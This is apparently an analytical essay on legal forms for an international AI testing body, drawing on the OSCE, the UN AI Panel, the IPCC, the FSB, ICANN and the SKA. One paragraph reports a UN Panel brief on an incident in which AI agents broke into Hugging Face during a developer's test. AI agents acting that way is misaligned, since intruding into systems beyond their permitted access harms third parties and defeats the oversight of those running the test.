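Agencies that want something firmer than a joint statement often sign a memorandum of understanding, as the United States and United Kingdom did for their AI safety institutes in April 2024. A non-binding memorandum records what each side intends to do. It might name contact points, divide the work and set out how each side will treat the other's documents. Officials can cite it to justify spending time and money on the project, and a side that ignores it will find it harder to get cooperation next time.

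If the American institute stopped sharing results, the British one could complain, but it couldn't get a court order or damages for breach of the memorandum. A memorandum also doesn't create a new legal person or authorise one signatory to bind the others. Two institutes that want to exchange a developer's secrets would therefore put the confidentiality terms in a separate, binding contract and leave the rest of their cooperation in the memorandum.

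A document's title alone does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement, because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted. Careful drafters of non-binding documents therefore state that the text creates no legal obligations, and use "will" where a treaty would use "shall".

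### Informal bodies with an office

The political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal counted roughly 150 informal intergovernmental organisations in a dataset published in 2021, while Charles Roger and Sam Rowan counted about 260 in theirs, from 2023. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. Vabulas and Snidal look for regular meetings without an independent secretariat or permanent staff. Roger and Rowan look for bodies that states founded with a non-binding document, even if those bodies have a large staff. The form is common by either count, but the totals include many bodies that do little except meet and so never need to sign a lease.

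The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its mandate states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to the FATF's standards. Foreign banks are likely to be suspicious of a country that appears on one of its public lists of weak performers. Officials lent by other governments do much of the inspecting. The FATF can operate without its own legal personality because it relies on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation. The OECD houses the FATF's secretariat in Paris, employs its staff and handles the members' contributions through its accounts.

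The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 participating states agree on lists of items, and each state then grants or refuses export licences under its own law. A small secretariat in Vienna supports them. The founding text provides for a secretariat with the staff it needs but leaves open who employs them and signs the lease. Those answers have to come from elsewhere, most likely from Austrian law, which dealt with the OSCE's status in Vienna.

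The Wassenaar Arrangement counts against the claim that informal bodies adapt quickly. It decides by consensus, and since 2022 disagreements with Russia, a participating state, have held up additions to its control lists. Several other states have introduced their own controls, for instance on quantum computers, without waiting for the Arrangement. They could do this because each had kept its own powers, which is an advantage of the informal form, but the common lists fell behind.

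Another proposal by Adan and colleagues is a small secretariat with joint funding. If the Network adopted it, the money would have to go into an account in somebody's name, and the staff would need an employer. One member's institute could provide both, or an existing international organisation could, as the OECD does for the FATF. Adan and colleagues also mention rotation, as in the G7. Rotation works well enough for chairing meetings, but with a permanent staff it would mean moving contracts and confidential files to a new government every year or so.

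### What the OSCE's field missions paid for informality

The OSCE is the hardest case for supporters of this form. It began as a diplomatic conference of national delegations, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Legalization of the OSCE* describes its original design as appropriate for that. Difficulties arose once it had a headquarters and sent missions abroad. In 1993, when its member states adopted a common decision on legal capacity, it had fewer than fifty people in its missions. By 2000, more than 3,000 people worked with 21 missions, and the yearly budget had grown from 12 million to 192 million euros, according to the OSCE (2000).

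*Making a credible case for a legal personality for the OSCE* (Brander, 2009) recounts that in 1992 a car dealer would accept only cash from the staff equipping one of the first missions. During Brander's own years as the OSCE's senior legal adviser, one bank refused to open an account without proof that the organisation was a legal entity. Missions usually relied on a memorandum with the host country that referred to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. But that convention has no clause on legal capacity, and in a dispute the other side could question whether the OSCE had been able to conclude the memorandum at all. Where the OSCE had no exemption, taxes and customs duties could take 18 to 23% of a project's funding, according to its *Report to the Ministerial Council on Strengthening the Legal Framework* (2015).

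The same report considers who might have to pay if a project went wrong. It could be the officials who ran it, the authorities of the country that benefited, or all the participating states "jointly and severally", which would let a claimant pursue any one of them for the whole sum. The report says only that this is arguable, but the uncertainty is itself a problem. Brander had to advise on whether a supervisor could be sued after someone shot at a staff member, and whether it would be safer to hand a delayed project to another organisation.

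Two local employees of OSCE missions went to prison in the 1990s after the authorities refused them immunity. Croatia arrested one, who worked for the Bosnian mission, while he was on duty, and he was sentenced to more than ten years. The other had worked for the mission in Kosovo and was sentenced to 14 years for alleged espionage. In Ukraine in 2014, the monitoring mission worked without legal status for its first three weeks, and its members had no immunity for the first twelve. The OSCE secretariat considered twelve weeks exceptionally fast for an agreement that a parliament had to ratify.

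Legal status helps mainly against governments and courts that are willing to respect it, so some of the worst incidents are weaker evidence for a treaty than they look. Völkerrechtsblog's *Basing the legal status of the OSCE on participating states' duty* (2016) mentions eight monitors abducted in Ukraine, but legal status is unlikely to deter people who kidnap unarmed observers. Civic Solidarity Platform's *The release of OSCE SMM staff members is a prerequisite* describes the detention of three Ukrainian staff members in occupied Luhansk and Donetsk in 2022. They had immunity but were still in detention in early 2026, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly.

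The participating states came close to fixing the problem in 2007. Legal experts met seven times between March and October and agreed on a draft convention of 25 articles covering personality, capacity and immunities. But some states wanted the OSCE to have a founding charter first, and Russia, Belarus, Armenia and four Central Asian states formally proposed one in September. Three footnotes in the draft convention referred to a charter that did not exist. Other states thought the convention alone would be enough. Ministers failed to agree in Madrid in November, and the chairman could only attach the text to his closing statement. A working group continued to discuss the options until 2022. Simonet and Lüber's *The OSCE and Its Legal Status* compares the effort to the labours of Sisyphus.

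Defenders of the status quo can reply that the missions operated anyway. Finland told the OSCE in the 1990s that the lack of special rules seemed to have caused "no major problems" in practice. Other governments feared that a convention would slow down an organisation they valued for its quick response to conflicts, and in 2014 they did instruct it to deploy to Ukraine within 24 hours. Austria, which chaired the OSCE in 2000, had already rejected the argument about flexibility, saying that an organisation's flexibility depends on its mandate and resources, whatever its legal basis. The OSCE secretariat takes a middle position, that projects succeed but are more expensive, more cumbersome and riskier than they need to be. Much of that extra risk falls on local employees and on managers who sign contracts, neither of whom chose the arrangement.

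The Network has so far avoided these problems because it has no staff or property of its own. A tester at the British institute has a British employer, which also signed the contract for the servers the tester uses. This could change if members sent a joint team to a developer's offices in another country. Each tester would work for a different government under a different contract, and might have no immunity.

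## The case for a unit inside an existing organisation

A joint testing team could have a single employer without a new treaty if an existing organisation agreed to host it, as the OECD did for the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force. In law, a hosted body is part of its host, even if it has its own name, chair and website. The host already has the capacity to contract, immunities in many countries, a payroll and a purchasing department. Supporters of hosting argue that a new unit can use all of these from its first day. The states concerned don't have to ratify anything, because they accepted the host's legal status when they joined it.

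If the United Nations hosted the evaluator, the UN would be the contracting party and own the test records. The evaluator's director could sign the access agreement only with authority delegated under the UN's financial rules. A developer's files would also be safe from search by national authorities, because the 1946 convention protects documents the UN holds as well as those it owns. If the evaluator broke the agreement, the developer would normally have to pursue the UN outside the courts, because the UN is immune from suit. The UN's staff rules would determine whom the evaluator could hire and at what salary, which might be a problem when AI companies want the same people.

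The head start is mainly legal. The host's governing body still has to approve the unit, which also needs money and staff. The unit inherits any gaps in the host's legal position too. Only 162 of the UN's 193 members had joined the 1946 convention by late 2025, according to *Advisory Centre as a related organization of the United Nations* (2025), a paper prepared for UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law.

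### The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and settled its terms in August 2025. Resolution 79/325, the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), places the Panel "within the United Nations". The resolution has no clause on legal personality, contracts or property, and it doesn't need one, because the UN is already a legal person that can make contracts and own property. The Panel is to produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary.

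The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the secretariat, and the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO supply some of its staff. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also credits nine rapporteurs from UN departments and agencies and three drafting staff from the United Nations University. A newly founded organisation would have had to recruit such a team from outside. However, the secretariat says in its acknowledgements that the Panel could not have done its work without donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

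The UN owns the copyright in the report, but the Panel is responsible for its content, and a disclaimer separates the findings from the UN's views. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the findings. An organisation hosting an evaluator could similarly own the test records while the evaluator alone decides what they show.

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029. They are unpaid, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* excluded employees of the UN system, so they are not UN officials and don't have officials' immunities. The UN has instead designated them experts on mission, as the preliminary report mentions. The 1946 convention has this category for people who do a task for the UN without joining its staff. Under UN regulations issued in 2002, each member has promised not to take instructions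 from any government or other source.

Section 22 of the convention gives experts on mission immunity from arrest, immunity from lawsuits over what they say, write or do in the course of the mission, and inviolability for their papers. The immunity from lawsuits continues after the mission ends. Because of the designation, Panel members probably have these protections in every state that has joined the convention, including when they work from home. In a 1989 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that section 22 covers experts whether or not they travel, and that they can rely on it against their own state unless that state has made a valid reservation. The opinion concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whose government would not let him travel to present a report.

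A second opinion, from 1999, concerned a case closer to what an AI expert might face. Companies in Malaysia had sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for defamation over a magazine interview. The Court held that he was immune because he had spoken in the course of his mission. If an AI company sued a Panel member over a passage in the Panel's report, the member would have a similar defence. But the Secretary-General must waive an expert's immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

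Section 22 does not protect the work a Panel member does in their ordinary job. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, counts four members whose main positions are at large US technology companies. If one of them kept Panel drafts on an employer's laptop, it might be hard to separate the protected papers from the company's own.

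The Panel's first brief, in September 2026, dealt with an incident close to what an evaluator would study. During an OpenAI test, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. But the Panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, so it would probably need a new decision from the General Assembly before it could start testing an unreleased model, even though the UN has the legal capacity to sign an access agreement for one.

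### The climate panel and its member governments

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, also without a treaty. The WMO houses the secretariat in Geneva and administers the trust fund that pays for meetings and scientists' travel. Thousands of scientists volunteer to write the reports while keeping their jobs at universities and institutes.

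The IPCC's hosts supply its legal capacity but do not run it. A plenary of member governments adopts its budget and procedures, and governments approve the summary of each report line by line. An assessment takes six or seven years, which Oweke attributes partly to this structure.

In October 2026 the IPCC's member governments suspended a meeting in Addis Ababa without agreeing on a budget of only about 10 million Swiss francs for the following year. They settled the matter online on 4 December (Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). Some governments that opposed publishing the next reports in 2028 had proposed a partial budget that would have limited the work, but they dropped the idea after China joined the majority (La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*). The publication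 dates remain in dispute. The hosts' power to sign contracts did little to help, because the IPCC's members had not agreed what to spend.

The AI Panel has no plenary of governments, so it avoids line-by-line approval and can publish every year. But governments could not agree on detailed working procedures and left them out of the resolution, so, according to Oweke, the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules they will then administer. This would be a serious omission for an evaluator, because a developer would want to know before handing over a model who decides whether an unfavourable result is published and which of the host's staff may see the draft.

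### How the Global Partnership on AI divided the work

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to support research on responsible AI. The OECD hosted its secretariat in Paris, while separate expert centres in Montreal and Paris supported its working groups. A third centre opened in Tokyo in 2024.

The Global Partnership's centres had their own legal identities or belonged to national institutions. The one in Montreal was a Canadian non-profit, and the one in Paris was part of Inria, France's public computer science institute. A researcher hired for a project in Montreal would therefore have dealt with the non-profit, whereas a member of the secretariat worked for the OECD. This arrangement let each centre use national funding and its own purchasing rules, but anyone with a claim had to find out which body had signed the contract, because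 the Global Partnership was not a legal person and could not be sued.

The Partnership overlapped with the OECD's own work on AI, and many of the same governments took part in both. In July 2024, in New Delhi, they agreed to combine the two under the Partnership's name. The combined partnership had 44 member countries, six of them outside the OECD, and all were to take part as equals. Because the Partnership had no treaty, nobody had to amend or dissolve one. But equality inside the Partnership doesn't give India or Brazil a vote in the OECD Council, which controls the OECD's overall budget and rules.

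A hosted evaluator could split its work in the same way. The host would employ a small coordinating staff, and national institutes would sign access agreements and run the tests. This would spare the host most of the risk of handling models, but developers would again deal with several institutes under different national laws.

### Three homes for the Network's secretariat

*Safer together* set out three options for hosting the secretariat of the Network of AI safety institutes shortly before the Network first met in November 2024. The article is based on a report by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The table summarises the article's assessment of each option and adds who would probably have to sign the secretariat's contracts.

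| Option | Probable signatory | Expected benefit | Expected drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat rotates among members | Whichever institute or government has the post | Members share influence over the agenda | Priorities shift and knowledge gets lost at each handover |
| Secretariat stays in one country | That country's institute or government | Stable staff and long-term planning | Other members may suspect bias |
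| An intergovernmental organisation hosts it | The host | Wider credibility and shared funding | Slow procedures, less focus on the most advanced AI, and harder dealings with companies |

The article compares the second option to the World Bank, but the comparison holds only for location. The World Bank is a treaty organisation with its own legal personality, which a secretariat inside a national institute would lack.

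The article lists legal immunity for the member institutes as a benefit of the third option, but this seems to overstate the protection. If the OECD hosted the secretariat, its immunities would cover its own staff, property and archives in the countries that grant them. A tester who stayed on the payroll of the British or Japanese institute would not become immune merely because the OECD organised the meetings. The OECD would need to appoint the tester as its own official or expert, under an immunity agreement that covers the appointment.

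The Network has since moved closest to the second option, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

### A new body that wants a tie to the UN

The UN's trade law commission has been preparing an Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution to help governments, especially those of developing countries, deal with claims by foreign investors. Its planners want it to have its own legal personality along with some of the advantages of belonging to the UN. Article 9 of its statute contains the usual clause on contracts, property and legal proceedings, and makes the Centre's archives inviolable. In July 2025 the commission agreed to proceed with preparations on the basis that the Centre would aim to become a "related organization" of the UN.

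A related organisation remains a separate legal person and signs a relationship agreement with the UN. According to UNCITRAL's paper for a meeting in Paris in December 2025, the Centre could, as a related organisation, follow UN staff standards, take part in the UN pension fund and use UN travel documents where states recognise them. Delegates generally supported basing the Centre's administration on the UN's. An AI evaluator might want the same arrangements, because experienced UN staff could then join it without losing their pension rights.

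The Centre would not automatically get the UN's immunities, however. The immunities in its statute apply only in its members' territory. The planners could add a reference to the 1946 convention that would require members to treat the Centre as they treat the UN, but this would not bind other states. The Centre might need a separate agreement with a non-member state before signing a contract or sending staff there. The International Organization for Migration, another related organisation, has 175 member states but no general immunity treaty, and its protection under bilateral agreements varies widely.

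The UN trade law commission's regional centre in South Korea is in a simpler position because it is part of the UN. Its host agreement applies the 1946 convention directly to its property, officials and experts.

A relationship agreement also takes time, since both the Centre's governing committee and the General Assembly would have to approve it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea signed one in December 1997, and the Assembly did not approve it until the following September, although the two sides applied it provisionally in the meantime. That agreement has a clause worth copying for AI, which lets either side withhold information if it judges that disclosure would breach confidentiality or rights in proprietary material. With such a clause, a separate evaluator could cooperate with the UN without sharing a developer's secrets, whereas a unit inside the UN would be withholding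 them from its own organisation.

### Control by the host's members

Critics of hosting worry most about control. The Assembly adopted the resolution on the AI Panel by consensus, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and two abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the US representative calling the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". An evaluator in that position would be asking American companies for access to their models while the US government disputed its legitimacy. The Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms during a review in 2027, before the first members finish their three years.

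Supporters can point out that the Panel went ahead despite the American vote and that two of its members are from the United States. Under a consensus rule like the OSCE's, a single government could have stopped the appointments. A developer would also have some protection if the host closed its evaluator, because the host would have signed the access agreement. The host's confidentiality duties would normally continue, and the developer would still have somebody to claim against.

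Control can come from the host's officials as well as its members. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, and says that governments wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical help. They also did not want ODET to be the Panel's only source of support. ODET nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that ODET has its own policy mandate. They want a firewall between the secretariat and the Panel's scientific work, and pooled funding instead of donations from individual governments. They also note that the Panel's report names the donors without giving amounts or conditions, though they do not treat this as evidence of capture.

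The UN has created a partial firewall by having the drafting staff report to the Panel on the substance of the text and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. This is sensible, but the university still employs the staff, and the Panel has no payroll of its own to hire replacements. Hosted evaluators would have the same weakness unless the founding decision gave their director a say in appointments and a budget that the host could not redirect.

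### Slow purchases and unwanted data

*Safer together* predicts that an intergovernmental host would respond slowly to new risks and make it harder for AI companies to share models. The UN's financial regulations, for example, treat effective international competition as a general principle of procurement. An evaluator with three weeks before a model's release would hardly have time to hold a tender for computing power. The host could reduce this problem by agreeing prices with several suppliers in advance and letting the evaluator's director approve purchases below a set amount.

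The AI Panel shows that a hosted body can work quickly on some tasks. Its members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. But they were writing a report from existing research, so their speed is weak evidence about how fast the UN could rent a secure data centre or negotiate an access agreement.

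A host might also refuse to store model weights or dangerous test results, because it would have to pay to secure them and answer for any leak. Its legal protection would not prevent theft. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, and the public learned of it only when journalists reported it the following January.

The evaluator could leave the weights with the developer and test the model over a network connection, or have a national institute hold them. The host would then receive only the results it was willing to keep, which would make hosting easier to accept. However, the host's inviolability would not normally cover a copy of the weights that a national institute held for its own use. The founders would do better to agree with the host on which material it will store before they promise developers the host's protection.

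## The case for a private-law body in a host state

Founders who want neither a treaty nor a host organisation can form an association, foundation or company under the ordinary law of one country. The evaluator could then become a separate legal person within weeks, without approval from parliaments or another organisation's governing body. It could contract and sue like any firm, and pay testers market salaries. A developer could also take it to court.

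Supporters also like the freedom to choose members. A treaty organisation's members are usually states, whereas an association can give votes to government agencies, universities, companies and individual scientists in whatever proportions its articles set. This matters for AI because much of the expertise in testing is inside companies. A private-law body is also easier to recognise abroad. The Arab Monetary Fund had trouble in England because its members had created it by treaty, but English courts, like those of most countries, routinely recognise companies validly formed abroad.

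However, the body is subject to the host state's ordinary law. It pays tax unless it qualifies for an exemption, and a local court can order it to hand over documents. It also has no rights against governments except those they agree to give it. In Switzerland, a body can reduce some of these drawbacks and still be set up quickly.

### Swiss law in two steps

The founders first incorporate the body. Under Article 60 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), an association with a scientific, charitable or other non-commercial purpose becomes a legal person as soon as its written articles show that it intends to be one. The articles must state its objects, resources and organisation, but no official has to approve them. Since 2023, an association that mainly collects or distributes charitable money abroad must usually also enter the commercial register, according to CAGI's *Association […]*, a set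 of model articles from a Geneva centre that helps international bodies settle there. A parliament can also give legal capacity to one named body by a special law, without the founders incorporating it, as Germany did for the board of the Adaptation Fund, which pays for climate projects.

A foundation has no members. Its founder sets aside assets for a fixed purpose, a board manages them, and a public authority checks that the board keeps to the purpose. A foundation would suit an evaluator whose donors want to stop later managers from changing its mission, while an association would suit one whose members want to vote on its work.

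A private-law body receives immunities only after it is established, if at all. Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) allows the Federal Council, the country's government, to grant them, normally through a negotiated agreement. They can include inviolability of archives, immunity from lawsuits and exemption from taxes, and the Council decides their scope case by case. Every applicant must be a non-profit of international utility that works in international relations. It must have its headquarters, a branch or activities in Switzerland, and its presence must be of special interest to the country.

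The Act lists thirteen kinds of institution that can qualify, including embassies, international courts and treaty organisations. An evaluator formed under private law would have to fit one of the first three categories in this table.

| Category | Main extra conditions | Would the evaluator qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| International institution (Article 7) | Has structures like those of an intergovernmental organisation and does similar work; a treaty, a resolution of such an organisation or a policy document from a group of states recognises it | Probably, if a summit declaration endorsed it |
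| Quasi-governmental organisation (Article 8) | Most members are states, public-law organisations or entities with governmental functions; has similar structures and operates in at least two states | Probably, if public testing institutes outnumber the other members |
| Other international body (Article 14) | Exceptional cases only: works closely with states or intergovernmental organisations on tasks normally theirs, plays a key role and has wide recognition; immunities must contribute substantially to its mandate | Possibly, but a new body would struggle to show this |
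| International non-governmental organisation (Articles 24 and 25) | Association or foundation under Swiss law with an international membership and public-interest aims | No immunities, though subsidies are possible |

Immunity therefore limits the choice of members. An association of ten public institutes and five companies would pass the majority test in Article 8. If seven more companies joined, it would fail and need recognition from a group of states or an exception under Article 14.

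A developer would have some protection against an evaluator with legal immunity. Article 28 requires the Federal Council to ensure, before it enters into a headquarters agreement, that the body will adopt a satisfactory way of settling contract disputes. The Council can also revoke immunities if a body abuses them. This power helps protect people who deal with the body, but it leaves the body more dependent on one government than a treaty organisation whose immunities are set out in its founding treaty. A Swiss grant of immunity also binds only Switzerland.

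### A health fund and a biosecurity foundation

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in January 2002 as a Swiss foundation. Its board has 20 voting seats, divided between donors and recipients. Governments hold most of them, but companies, private foundations, charities and people affected by the diseases also have seats. Until the end of 2008, the Fund was a private foundation hosted by the World Health Organization, which employed its staff.

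The Fund received its Swiss immunities by agreement in December 2004, nearly three years after it started and before the Host State Act existed. *Host State Act*, a summary by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), explains that the Act's implementing ordinance codified long-standing practice. The United States granted the Fund immunities by executive order in 2006. In other countries, the Fund has had to seek protection from each government separately. The money it brings for medicines puts it in a stronger bargaining position than an AI evaluator would have if it brought a list of tests.

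The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) does work closer to the evaluator's. Among other things, it helps firms that make DNA to order check that they aren't supplying parts of a dangerous pathogen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent organisation with planned headquarters in Geneva (NTI 2024). Its first executive director was to work as a consultant to NTI until IBBIS became a legal entity, so NTI supplied the legal capacity in the meantime.

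IBBIS is now a Swiss foundation. StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation* lists its registered purpose as protecting science and reducing the risk of catastrophes from the deliberate or accidental misuse of biotechnology. It can sign contracts and own property, but it has no immunities unless the Federal Council grants them separately. Article 8 would be an awkward basis for a grant because it depends on an organization's members, and a foundation has none. IBBIS would probably have to rely on recognition by states or on the exception in Article 14. Without a grant, a Swiss court could order it to disclose confidential screening data.

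### Why the Financial Stability Board became an association

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for risks to the world's financial system. The G20 countries founded it in April 2009, after the financial crisis, and for almost four years it had no legal form. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, a treaty-based bank for central banks, housed its secretariat.

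At their Los Cabos summit in June 2012, the G20 leaders endorsed recommendations to put the Financial Stability Board (FSB) on "an enduring organisational footing" (FSB, 2013). They wanted it to have legal personality, and the Board described the change as part of strengthening its capacity, resources and governance. The leaders also wanted to proceed gradually, and FSB (2018) presents the Swiss association as the way to do this. The members adopted the association's articles in Zürich on 28 January 2013, seven months after the summit, and no parliament had to ratify them.

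The articles keep the new legal person apart from the Board's policy work. Under Article 10 (FSB, 2013), a separate charter governs that work, and decisions made under the charter create no legal rights or obligations under the articles. Members can also step back from a decision that conflicts with their legal or policy frameworks.

A private-law association would suit the Network of AI testing institutes. It could employ a secretariat and hold a shared budget while the Network's guidance remained voluntary, and the American institute could still decline to take part in a joint test. The change would be modest, though. After the Financial Stability Board became an association, its secretariat stayed at the Bank for International Settlements, which pays most of its costs. Defenders of informal networks can also point out that the Board coordinated a good deal of post-crisis reform before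 it became an association.

### ICANN's contracts and its Californian address

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, which lets a computer find a website from its name. It has been a Californian non-profit corporation since 1998. No treaty gives it authority, so it governs through contracts. Registries, the companies that run endings such as .com, sign registry agreements, and registrars, which sell names to the public, sign accreditation agreements. Both are standard forms that usually aren't negotiated. Companies accept them because nearly the whole internet relies on the list of endings that ICANN coordinates. AI evaluators have no comparable list from which they could exclude a model.

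ICANN is subject to US sanctions law because it is based in the United States. To accredit a registrar from a sanctioned country, it needs a licence from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. ICANN's *Jurisdiction Sub-Group Final Report and Recommendations* (2018) found that ICANN's terms did not oblige it to apply for a licence, and that OFAC could refuse one. People in sanctioned countries also had difficulty applying for new top-level domains in 2012. Some registrars outside the United States also appeared to apply US sanctions to their own customers, perhaps because they thought their contract with ICANN required it or because they had copied a US company's terms.

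The sub-group wanted ICANN to promise to use its best efforts to obtain licences, and to pursue a general licence covering whole classes of transaction. ICANN made the first change in stages in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Work Stream 2*. The general licence requires the Treasury to amend its regulations. ICANN had hoped to finish its work on the general licence by mid-2024 but still listed it as in progress in September 2025. Sanctions can also affect the data services a body buys from American companies.

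US courts have been a less predictable source of trouble. In 2014, people who had won American judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks tried to seize .ir, Iran's national top-level domain, through ICANN. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt in 2016 because it would have harmed other users. In April of that year, a California judge stopped ICANN from assigning .africa to the registry that the African Union supported, after a rival applicant sued. ICANN had not lost either case by the time .africa went live in February 2017, but the California litigation had delayed the domain for most of a year.

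Several governments and civil society groups have long disliked this arrangement. Digital Watch's *Jurisdiction issues in focus at ICANN60* records that Brazil objected to the sub-group's report. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, complained that the report did not address ICANN's location. But one benefit of the arrangement is that anyone with a legal claim against ICANN has a court that can hear it. If ICANN had the immunities of a treaty organisation, the .africa applicant might have had only ICANN's internal review.

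An AI evaluator could reduce these problems by choosing its seat carefully. If it had its seat in California and the US government sanctioned a Chinese developer, it might need American permission to test that developer's model. If it had its seat in Switzerland, the US government would no longer be the main authority deciding whether it could sign a contract to test the model. It would still be subject to Swiss sanctions, however, and US sanctions could still affect it if it relied on American suppliers.

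### From a British company to a treaty organisation

The Square Kilometre Array is a pair of giant radio telescopes under construction in South Africa and Australia, with headquarters at Jodrell Bank in England. A British company, the SKA Organisation, took charge of the project in 2011. Two years later its strategy committee advised the board that a treaty organisation would suit an international project with a lifetime of more than 50 years.

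Governments then spent most of a decade on the change. According to SKAO's *The makings of an international science organisation*, negotiators first met in Rome in October 2015 and initialled the final text in May 2018, and seven countries signed it in March 2019. The convention needed five ratifications, including those of the three hosts, Australia, South Africa and the UK (UKRI's *UK ratifies SKA Observatory Convention*). Britain provided the last one needed in December 2020 (Cavallaro 2020, *SKA Observatory in final sprint before official launch*). The headquarters team had hoped the Council would first meet in June 2020, but it first met in February 2021. Throughout this time the company employed staff, managed the budget and continued the design work.

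The new Observatory then had to take over the company's staff, assets and finances. Its in-house lawyer, Theunis Kotze, said treaty organisations were normally "born out of nothing" and knew of no book on how to make one from a company. Planning started early. Berry (2019), in slides on the transition, scheduled policy drafting from late 2018 so that the Council could approve the policies as soon as possible. According to SKAO, the Council had to approve them before any staff or assets could move. The company's chair and director-general kept their posts at the Observatory (Engineering News' *SKA Observatory officially comes into being*), which must have made the handover easier.

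Not everything carried over to the Observatory. It has immunities in Britain, but SKAO's *Our legal status* explains that its legal status prevents it from registering as a company or obtaining charitable status, even though it meets the requirements. Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland had helped with the design, but none had yet completed the steps to join when the Council first met.

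The telescope is good evidence that a private company can do years of useful work while governments negotiate. It also suggests that founders should prepare for conversion from the start. An evaluator's access agreements would name the company as the party, and under ordinary contract law a company can't transfer its duties without the other party's consent. The founders could include that consent in the first agreement, along with terms for moving model weights and test records to a successor. A developer might hesitate because it could sue the company, but the successor might be immune. It would probably ask for an arbitration clause in return.

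### What AI company leaders proposed in 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies made several proposals for new institutions in 2026, but they said more about what such a body should do than about its legal form.

In May, OpenAI supported a US-led global governance body that would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) describes it as a formal multilateral framework, which could be created with or without a treaty. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a US-led international forum of government representatives and technical experts. It would set standards, analyse risks and give participants who follow the rules access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) mentions no legal form for the forum. Altman's precedents don't indicate one either,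 because the International Atomic Energy Agency is a treaty organisation, while international financial standards come partly from the FSB, a Swiss association.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, came closest to naming a legal form when he proposed on 14 July a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as private, industry-funded and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would share models with the new body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. The proposal implies an American private-law body with a public supervisor. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that it was still unclear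 who would pay, whether the body would have guaranteed access to models, and how it would handle findings that the government might want to classify.

By September the plan no longer had a government supervisor. A draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with other developers (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) then reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

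The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to a Chinese account of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The working group had not decided who could join or whether the Authority would run tests itself. The Authority's enforcement powers were also unsettled, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). None of these accounts gives its legal form. Three companies acting without a government can only use private law, so despite its name the Authority would presumably be a non-profit corporation or an association.

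OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes it as hosted by the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit, but doesn't explain whether Appia has its own legal personality, so a company that wants to sign a contract with it would have to ask.

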